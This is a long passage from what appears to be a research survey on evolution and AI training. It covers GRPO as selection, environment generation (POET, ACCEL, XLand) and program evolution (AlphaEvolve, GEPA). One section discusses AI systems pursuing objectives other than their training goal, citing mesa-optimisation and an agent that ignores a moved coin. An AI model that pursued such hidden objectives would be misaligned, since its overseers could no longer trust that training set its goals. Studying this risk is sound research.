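The most important difference for safety is probably that weights do not reproduce. Genomes contain stretches of DNA called transposons, which spread by inserting copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, sometimes harming the organism. Any process that rewards copying lets such elements spread. A weight in a neural network cannot make extra copies of itself, so a single training run does not favour traits for their ability to spread. Dan Hendrycks's argument that selection will make AI systems selfish is about competition among many systems, and it needs separate support.

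### Could the competitors be inside the model?

Selection may happen within a single model rather than among whole models. A network can contain several partial solutions to a problem, and these may compete during training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) studies this in small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks solve it by arranging the numbers in circles. For a clock with 59 hours, there are 29 possible circles, each with the numbers in a different order. The random starting weights contain traces of all 29, but usually only three to five survive training.

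The researchers called the circles "species" and looked for what helped them survive. Circles that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85, and so did those that grew faster in the first few steps. A simple classifier using both measures separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. When the researchers made one circle much stronger than the others before training, it nearly always survived. Giving the network more room to represent each number let more circles survive, much as a richer habitat supports more species.

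The circles compete for limited resources, but they don't reproduce. Each one grows or shrinks, and training only selects among the circles present at the start. This is more like seedlings competing for light than species evolving. The circles also depend on each other, since the network could not solve the task with only one and needed three to reach almost no error. Predator-prey equations from ecology fit the data closely, but they had so many adjustable terms that they overfitted, and their predictions soon became unstable. Simple linear equations worked better, but in these equations one circle's strength can make another grow from nothing, whereas a species can't grow from a population of zero.

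The answers that a model samples during reinforcement learning are a better candidate. In GRPO, a model's attempts at a problem vary, those that score well leave more successors than the others, and later attempts resemble them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe GRPO as being like natural selection. They derive an equation for the probability $p$ of a wrong answer:

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2 .$$

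$\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The replicator equation has $p(1-p)$ in place of the squared bracket, so this is the same slowing that Hennes and colleagues found. $J$ is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a checker passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.7, and training should still drive out the wrong answers, only more slowly than with a perfect checker. If it passes 60% of correct programs and 70% of wrong ones, $J$ is −0.1 and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and the model switched from improving to getting worse where $J$ crossed zero, as the equation predicts.

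The equation also reproduces two features of selection without mutation. When several approaches are correct, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest, and an approach that the model never tries cannot spread. A language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability, but that may not help much in practice. With 16 attempts per round, a good approach that appears once in a million attempts will turn up about once in 62,500 rounds. The analysis treats approaches as separate options, but in a real model they share weights, so rewarding one can make a related one more likely even if the model has never tried it on that problem.

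The mathematical part of the question is fairly clear. A natural policy gradient step on simple choices follows the same equation as selection, and an ordinary policy gradient step nearly does. Selection acting on very small mutations averages out to gradient descent. Whether to call gradient descent Darwinian depends on what counts as an individual. Models within a single training run do not qualify, because there is only one. Circuits compete but do not reproduce. Sampled answers come close to qualifying, so the term fits reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Whole models can still be selected in the outer loop, where developers compare training runs and keep the better ones.

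### Which warnings from evolution carry over?

The best-known warning drawn from the comparison with evolution is that training an AI towards a goal gives no assurance that the AI will pursue it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this by pointing out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many of us use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues more formally that an optimiser that selects systems only by their performance may produce one that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective from the first. Evolution and humans are one of its examples.

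Critics reply that this compares the wrong things. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, answering the LessWrong question *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. On this view, evolution corresponds to the outer loop, and gradient descent corresponds to the learning within a brain. Genes set up the brain's rewards and learning rules but cannot directly adjust what an adult has come to value, whereas gradient descent changes the trained network directly.

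In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist grants that evolution and gradient descent differ but denies that this changes the lesson. He says human evolution is the only case we have of an outer optimisation loop producing an inner general intelligence.

The modest form of the warning still holds despite the differences. Any method that adjusts a system according to its performance in training does not determine what the system will do when circumstances change. But this point does not depend on the comparison with Darwinian selection, and experiments on neural networks support it more directly. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right.

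The analogy between evolution and training does not by itself show that models will depart from what they were trained for as drastically as humans departed from what evolution selected for. Modern contraception spread within a few generations, too fast for evolution to respond. Developers can retrain a model within days, but only once they notice a problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the differences between gradient descent and natural selection to support their pessimism. They suggest that humans became capable of real friendship partly because our genes had no room for a complete guide to faking it, so building people who cared was simpler. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns and might never need that solution. This is a fair reason not to expect human kindness to appear in AI by itself. But if the differences are large enough to stop the good outcomes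 of human evolution from carrying over to AI, they should also make us less sure that the bad outcomes will.

Some researchers also expect AI abilities to make a sudden jump, which they call a sharp left turn, and to outpace the methods that keep AI safe. They compare it to the explosive growth of human abilities over a period that was tiny by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause specific to evolution. In most species, animals take billions of learning steps during their lives, and nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Once humans began using culture to pass on what they had learned, knowledge could suddenly accumulate. AI training already keeps the result of every step, so it has no comparable loss of learning to fix.

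Pope slightly overstates the contrast. Other species pass on some of what they learn: young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and songbirds learn songs from older birds. Language models, meanwhile, lose what they work out during a task unless someone saves it or trains on it. Models could therefore still improve quickly if they began to keep and share much more of what they learn in use. The speed would depend on how developers built that memory, and the pace of human evolution is a poor guide to it.

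## Can automatically generated environments produce generally capable agents?

Species never ran out of new problems, because each was part of the environment of others. An AI model in training usually faces only the tasks that people prepared, and once it can do them all, it has nothing left to learn. Generating environments automatically is the third pillar of Clune's thesis and the one he expected to be hardest. Researchers have tried it with simulated walkers, mazes, video games and, most recently, language models.

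### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross ground with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough patches. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained network. It builds up a list of up to 20 courses, each with its own network, by repeating three steps:

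1. Copy some of the courses that their networks can already cross and change the copies at random, for example by making the stumps taller. Keep a copy only if the network that will start on it scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are much too hard or too easy. Prefer unusual copies, and drop the oldest courses when the list is full.
2. Train each network on its own course. Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies, with 512 noisy copies per update, but other reinforcement learning methods should also work.
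3. Test the networks on each other's courses. If a visiting network beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

In one run, the network on the flat course had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied the course, added small stumps and started a copy of the network there. The copy kept tripping, and over several hundred updates it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved it back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The original crouching network reached 309 with the same amount of training.

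Training directly on POET's hard courses failed badly, with best scores between 14 and 40, because the walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle rather than risk a fall. A curriculum that moved gradually from flat ground towards each target course solved many of the easier courses but fell well short on the harder ones. When Wang and colleagues switched off the transfers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

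Turning off the transfers is the fairest of these tests. The other two favour POET somewhat, because the targets were courses it had already solved. The gradual curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on each target's own line of descent, which excludes the training POET did on other courses in parallel. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

Each network was also trained on only one course with a fixed layout, so POET provides little evidence about general ability. It could not generate obstacles outside its short list. *Enhanced POET* (2020) widened the range of terrain and introduced a measure of novelty that did not depend on the details of walking, but it still generated only walking terrain.

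### Rewarding the right kind of failure

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points make sense only for that walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule that would work in any environment. Their main test was a maze in which an agent must find a goal while seeing only nearby squares. Placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze, and a generator rewarded for making the agent fail walls off the goal.

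Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent called the antagonist. It rewards the generator for the gap between the antagonist's score and that of the agent in training, the protagonist:

$$\text{regret}=U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist}).$$

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero, or for a trivial one, because both do equally well. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If quicker solutions score higher, the easiest of these mazes bring the most reward, because the antagonist finishes them sooner. Once the protagonist has learned to solve them, the generator has to produce harder ones.

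In theory, if the generator and both agents each reached their best response to the others, the protagonist would solve every solvable environment, provided a single strategy could solve them all. Training isn't guaranteed to reach that point, and in this case it didn't. On two difficult human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against the purely hostile generator succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with randomly placed walls solved neither maze.

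Training a generator is difficult. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the generator with an evolutionary search called ACCEL, which uses estimated regret as the fitness of a level. ACCEL keeps an archive of high-regret levels, trains one agent on them, makes small random edits to them, and adds an edited level to the archive if its regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, it soon produced complex mazes. On a test maze far larger than any in training, its agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the best competing method, which selects high-regret levels from randomly generated ones.

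On the walker's terrain, ACCEL used less than 0.5% of the simulated experience that POET used. Its single network solved 12% of a varied set of extremely hard courses, compared with 1% for the method without edits. It rarely succeeded on courses modelled on those POET's specialists had solved, though that test was harder for ACCEL because the exact layout kept changing. Parker-Holder and colleagues see this as a trade-off between specialising and generalising.

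### How hard should a task be?

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score, so these methods estimate regret instead. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates in a robot navigation task. One rose slightly with the agent's success rate and did not track useful difficulty, and the other tracked it only weakly. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

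The replacement was a simple score called learnability. If an agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$. The first factor is the chance of getting a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. A little calculus gives the same answer. Suppose training adjusts a number $z$ that sets the success rate through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p),$$

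so the same small change in $z$ raises the success rate about 13 times as much at 50% as at 2%.

The effect is stronger in GRPO, which reinforces a language model's better-than-average attempts at a problem. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the probability that eight attempts all fail is $0.98^8$, or about 85%.

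| Success rate | Learnability | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 15% |

GRPO partly compensates for rare successes by dividing by the spread of the scores in each group, so a lone success among eight attempts counts about 2.6 times as much as a success in an evenly split group. This doesn't help in the 85% of groups where every attempt fails.

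Rutherford and colleagues built a method that selects training levels by learnability. By default, it tests the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and divides training between these and new random ones. It beat ACCEL and the other methods they tested on four sets of navigation tasks. The method never mutates a level, so in these tasks, choosing well among random levels worked better than evolving them with a poor fitness score. Evolution should help more when useful levels are so rare that random sampling hardly ever finds one, as seems to have happened on the walker's terrain.

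The method also depends on fast trials. A maze simulator can run thousands of levels in moments, but an agent writing software may take hours on one attempt, so measuring its success rate on every candidate task would take a long time.

Learnability can also give a high score to a task with nothing to learn. An agent guessing coin tosses will be right half the time however long it trains, so the task gets the highest possible score. True regret would be zero, because no agent can do better. But PAIRED's working estimate would usually be above zero, since it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average.

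### General ability inside one playground

DeepMind tested adaptive tasks on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D playground where players move coloured objects around ramps and platforms. A program creates tasks by combining worlds, opponents and goals such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, Stooke and colleagues, 2021) describes training agents there by reinforcement learning on tasks that passed a filter. A task passed if the agent rarely did very well on it, the agent usually did better than a player acting at random, and the random player scored badly, which showed that luck was not enough to succeed.

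The right thresholds change as an agent improves, so the team tuned them with population-based training. Training ran for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. This is a low bar, because the agent only had to satisfy the goal for a single moment.

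The team also removed parts of the system and measured how agents' scores on their weaker tasks changed. Scores fell by about 65% without the task filter, which adapted the tasks to the agent, and by about 20% without population-based training, which did the evolutionary tuning. The evolutionary tuning therefore helped, but much less than adapting the tasks did.

A later agent, AdA, had to work out hidden rules, such as which two objects combine into a third. It played each task several times with its weights fixed, so it could improve only by remembering earlier attempts. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, drew AdA's training tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Two ways of selecting tasks near the limit of the agent's ability did far better than uniform sampling. Cutting the pool to 200 million tasks lowered the scores, especially for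 the larger of two models.

On 30 new handwritten tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people did, although the people complained of lag. It failed one task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in XLand. Even 25 billion tasks may not teach an agent an ordinary skill if the generator rarely produces tasks that require it.

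### Worlds from pretrained models

XLand can only rearrange a fixed set of objects, such as spheres and ramps, so it can never produce a kitchen. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a neural network that generates an interactive scene from a written description, and its developers hope to train agents in what NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* calls an "unlimited curriculum". However, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 can sustain a scene for only several minutes and retain at most a minute of what it has shown. It also has no information about the agent's goal, so something else has to set the task and judge the result.

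In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a small Gemini model to play video games using only the picture on the screen and a simulated keyboard and mouse. To train this agent further, one Gemini model proposes tasks in an unfamiliar world and another scores the agent's attempts. The team reports that the agent learned new skills this way, including in scenes made by Genie 3.

SIMA 2 comes closer than the other systems to Clune's picture of agents learning in endlessly varied worlds, but people still supplied much of its training material. Most of the training data by volume were recordings of people playing, and seven of the training environments were commercial games. The team measured performance numerically in two unfamiliar games but assessed it only qualitatively in Genie 3's scenes. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who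 studies AI and games at NYU, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded.

*OMNI* (2023) used a language model to pick out which learnable tasks were also interesting. Agents trained on those tasks did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen only by how fast the agents were learning them. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also writes new environments as programs.

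### Language models that practise on generated tasks

Language models can set exercises for themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3. Running the program on 4 gives 11, which yields three kinds of puzzle: predict the output for 4, find an input that gives 11, or write a program that turns 4 into 11 and 5 into 13. The computer discards programs that crash, do something unsafe or give different outputs on different runs. The model gets no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solves, which is a rough version of the learnability rule.

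The "zero" in the title means that people wrote none of the training tasks. But the model had already been pretrained on human text, and people chose the three kinds of puzzle.

Agents need longer tasks, with tools and consequences that build up over many steps, but performance on them is harder to judge. To address this, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, first generate a mathematical decision problem and solve it. A language model then turns the problem into a set of tools. For example, a stock-control problem might become a shop's ordering system. Because the problem is solved first, the scoring does not depend on a model's judgment.

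Generating 3,300 environments cost a few cents per environment, or probably $100 to $200 in total. Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on three families of problems raised its average score on five families from 0.204 to 0.815. The model also improved on eight families it had not trained on, and on outside tests of tool use, travel planning and running an online shop for a simulated year. The outside tests are the most important evidence, because a model could do well on the generated problems just by getting used to their style.

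These environments were generated automatically, but their difficulty did not follow the model's progress as POET's did. Shen and colleagues suggest that a continually evolving supply of environments is possible. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists some systems that do adapt, including RLVE, which adjusts the difficulty of problems that a program can check, and GenEnv, in which the agent and a simulator change together.

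Some companies also specialise in building environments. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 from investors who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Plato raised $16 million for simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). These sums show that investors expect demand for such environments, but not how much of the work is automated. Investors would have little reason to fund these companies if a model could already produce every useful environment for a few cents, unless the companies are the ones automating the work.

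### Do the skills carry over?

A system that selects tasks for difficulty or novelty can drift towards tasks that nobody needs. Neither POET's selection of unusual courses nor the learnability score favours skills that are useful elsewhere. Letting a language model choose the tasks, as in *OMNI*, can limit this drift. Developers can also keep checking progress on outside tests, as Shen and colleagues did, and drop whole families of tasks that don't help, though identifying them takes further training runs.

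Faulty scoring is a worse problem than useless tasks because training on wrong scores can make a model worse. Computing the answers in advance or by running code avoids most scoring errors, but it only works for tasks with computable answers. SIMA 2 can try a much wider range of tasks because a model judges the results, but its training is only as reliable as that judge.

Agents may also learn the quirks of their simulator. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) argues that agents break down when conditions change because standard environments are hand-built and static. More variety should help. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a deeper objection in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, and they want agents to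 keep learning from real experience instead. They have a stake in the answer because they founded a company to build such agents.

Their objection is strongest for robots and for work that depends on how people react, and much weaker for programming. A sandboxed computer with a real compiler and real tests copies part of a programmer's workplace rather than simulating it, so an agent trained there meets fewer differences when it moves to real work. Simulated offices are somewhere in between, because they can reproduce the software exactly but can only approximate the colleagues and customers.

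### Open-endedness or curriculum design?

| System | What people supplied | What the system generated | How the tasks adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Types of obstacle, scoring, limits of 50 and 300 | Obstacle courses | Kept those within the limits |
| ACCEL | Rules of the maze or terrain | Layouts | Edited levels with high estimated regret |
| XLand (2021) | Objects, possible goals, form of the filter | Worlds and games | Filtered tasks by the agent's results |
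| SIMA 2 | Games, recordings of people playing | Tasks and scores; Genie 3 also made scenes | Relied on a model to propose suitable tasks |
| *Absolute Zero* | Pretraining text, three kinds of puzzle | Programs and inputs | Rewarded puzzles solved only sometimes |

Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are both new and learnable. All of these systems do so for a while, but mostly by finding new combinations within a range that people set. Environments written as code can vary far more, and the limit is more likely to be the range of ideas the model writing them can produce, which comes mostly from pretraining.

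So far, these systems mainly do curriculum design, and all except POET train their agents by gradient descent. Evolution supplied the edits in ACCEL and tuned the filter in XLand, but simpler ways of choosing tasks often did as well or better. The curriculum made a large difference, and a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty should become more valuable as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. None of these experiments has shown open-endedness in the stronger sense, which would require a system that keeps inventing new kinds of task and keeps improving on tests that people fixed beforehand, without anyone extending its range along the way.

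## What does evolving prompts and programs add to a fixed model?

Generated tasks improve a model only when developers train it on them, whereas searches over programs and prompts don't change its weights. These searches have beaten published results in mathematics and saved Google computing power, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from evolution and how much from the model that writes the candidate programs and prompts.

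### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with a system called FunSearch. One of its targets was the cap set problem. In a grid with three positions along each of eight dimensions, a cap set is a selection of points in which no three lie on a line. The grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch contained 496.

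To build cap sets, FunSearch searched for a short program that gives each point a priority. Fixed, human-written code then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In each round, a language model read two of the better programs so far and wrote a new one, and a computer ran it and counted the points in the resulting set. The best program built a cap set of 512 points, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

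Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tested what the language model added by replacing it with random changes. On a related problem whose perfect answer has 3,003 elements, two of five runs with the language model found that answer within 2.5 million programs. Runs with random changes never got past 2,763 elements, even after more than 50 million programs.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the idea from single functions to whole files with hundreds of lines. Their system uses Google's Gemini models and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, the code that runs a candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

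1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. Ask a Gemini model for a change to the parent, usually as blocks of code to find and replace.
4. Run the new program through the evaluator. Quick tests come first, so that weak programs never reach the expensive ones.
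5. Store the new program in the database with its scores.

The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, and from island models, in which several populations evolve separately and sometimes exchange members.

### What has AlphaEvolve achieved?

The table compares some of the main results with what they improved on. The last two rows come from Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and the rest come from the 2025 paper.

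| Task | Baseline | With AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Most spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a unit square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |
| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | Rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | Rule designed by experts | 23% faster |
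| Detecting genetic variants from DNA sequencing | Earlier version of the DeepConsensus model | 30% fewer errors |
| Power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution | 14% | Over 88% |

The first row concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice uses 49. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49, but they worked only in binary arithmetic or did not extend to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve reached 48 by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for multiplication methods. In all, Novikov and colleagues improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes.

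Researchers also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Most improvements were small, and many of the answers it only matched were probably already the best possible.

The scheduling rule shows what an evolved program can look like. Suppose a job needs a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory. The rule gives that machine the score

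$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other aims. Take a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3, because both fractions are a half. A machine with 4 cores and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because the two fractions are so unequal. Putting the job there would leave 56 GB of memory beside only 2 cores, and later jobs might be unable to use it. Google tested the rule in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measured the 0.7% after deploying it across all its data centres.

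The faster kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since the kernel became 23% faster, it must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which adds another 1% about every two days. The saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but on its own it does little for capability. The time it saved engineers may matter more, since AlphaEvolve found the rule in days and the same work had taken experts months.

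All these figures are Google's own. The figures compare AlphaEvolve's programs with the ones they replaced, not with what engineers, or Gemini without evolution, could have produced on the same budget. The same limits apply to the customer results quoted in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announced in July 2026 that the service was open to all cloud customers. For example, the payments company Klarna says it doubled the speed of a training pipeline after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks.

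### Evolving prompts with GEPA

A search can also evolve prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *GEPA* that reinforcement learning reduces a long attempt to a single score. A language model can read the whole attempt and use much more of the information in it.

GEPA runs a prompt on a few training problems and gives a language model the full record, including the reasoning, the tool calls and written feedback such as error messages. The model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same problems, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to its pool of candidate prompts.

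One task was to answer questions that require several documents. The original prompt named only the inputs and the output, a search query. The evolved prompt added that the first search usually finds only part of the answer, so the second should look for what is missing. It included an example in which the first document has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second search should be for the region.

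GEPA chooses the next prompt to change from a Pareto set, which here contains prompts with the best score on at least one problem. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves problems 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every problem, and picks A three times as often as B. B stays in the set despite having the lowest average, because it may contain a lesson that A lacks.

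On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always changed the best prompt and 5.1 when it kept the best four. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, this is good evidence for keeping candidates that are not the best overall.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Both methods used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and GRPO had 24,000 attempts on each task.

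| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
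| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks while using 3 to 13 times fewer attempts. The paper's headline figure, up to 35 times fewer, leaves out the attempts GEPA made after finding its best prompt.

GRPO's results look weak, though. After 24,000 attempts it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, and earlier comparisons with evolution strategies showed that its performance depends heavily on its setup. GEPA also received written feedback that GRPO could not use. The pattern across tasks is probably more reliable than the average. GEPA gained most on tasks with a procedure that can be explained in a page of instructions. Changing the weights helped more in competition mathematics, where the model mostly needs to reason better, although AIME-2025 has only 30 problems.

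### Does evolution do the work?

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve papers both report tests without evolution, in which the language model received the same starting prompt or program every time. None of FunSearch's five runs without evolution found the perfect answer with 3,003 elements, and their average result was clearly worse than with evolution after the same number of programs. AlphaEvolve also did worse without evolution on both problems tested. Building on earlier programs helped in these cases, but a search can do that very simply, without the many other parts of these systems.

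ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, is a good example. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, set out to reduce the number of programs a search has to try. Their system rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and learns which of several language models is suggesting the best changes. In one of its settings, the probability of choosing program $i$ as a parent is proportional to

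$$\frac{1}{1+N_i}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-\tilde F)}},$$

where $F_i$ is its score, $\tilde F$ is the median score, $N_i$ is the number of offspring it already has, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score counts. A program without offspring is therefore twice as likely to become a parent as an equally good one with a single offspring. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles after trying only 150 programs.

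Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that some of this efficiency came from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the problem stated the best known total radius, suggested placing larger circles near the centre, and recommended a software library. The system found its record packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that left out most of the hints.

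Gideoni and colleagues, one of whom works at Sakana AI, then gave every method the same prompts and budget. Their first baseline asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch, puts a random selection of the programs that ran without errors into the next prompt, and repeats this a few times. This second baseline builds on earlier programs but doesn't try to choose the better ones.

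On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second baseline matched or beat it on six. On ten programming contests, with 50 programs per contest, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The third comparison was with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine learning competitions. With 24 hours for each of ten competitions, the second baseline beat AIDE on six, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. Building on earlier programs therefore seems to help on some tasks, but there is little sign that elaborate rules for choosing parent programs add much at these budgets. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the result on any one problem is weak evidence.

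How people formulated a problem mattered more than which search method they used. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

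*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems. Changing numerical constants was the most common kind of edit, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The team also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their constants with ordinary optimisation software, using 24 trials for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the whole run. Evolution may have helped find the structure of these programs, but it was an inefficient way to tune their constants.

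### Training the model during the search

All these searches leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead train the model on the problem while it tries to solve it. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps an archive of earlier solutions. In each of 50 rounds, it picks promising ones as starting points, generates 512 new attempts, and updates the weights by reinforcement learning. A run costs about $500.

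Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ gives the best attempts more weight. Compare a safe approach that always scores 0.5 with a risky one that scores 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. The safe approach has the better average, 0.5 against 0.1. With $\beta=10$, the formula gives 5.0 for the safe approach and 7.7 for the risky one, so training would favour the risky one.

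The team also ran independent sampling and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. Each method had 25,600 attempts at each of three mathematical problems.

| Method | Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
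| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

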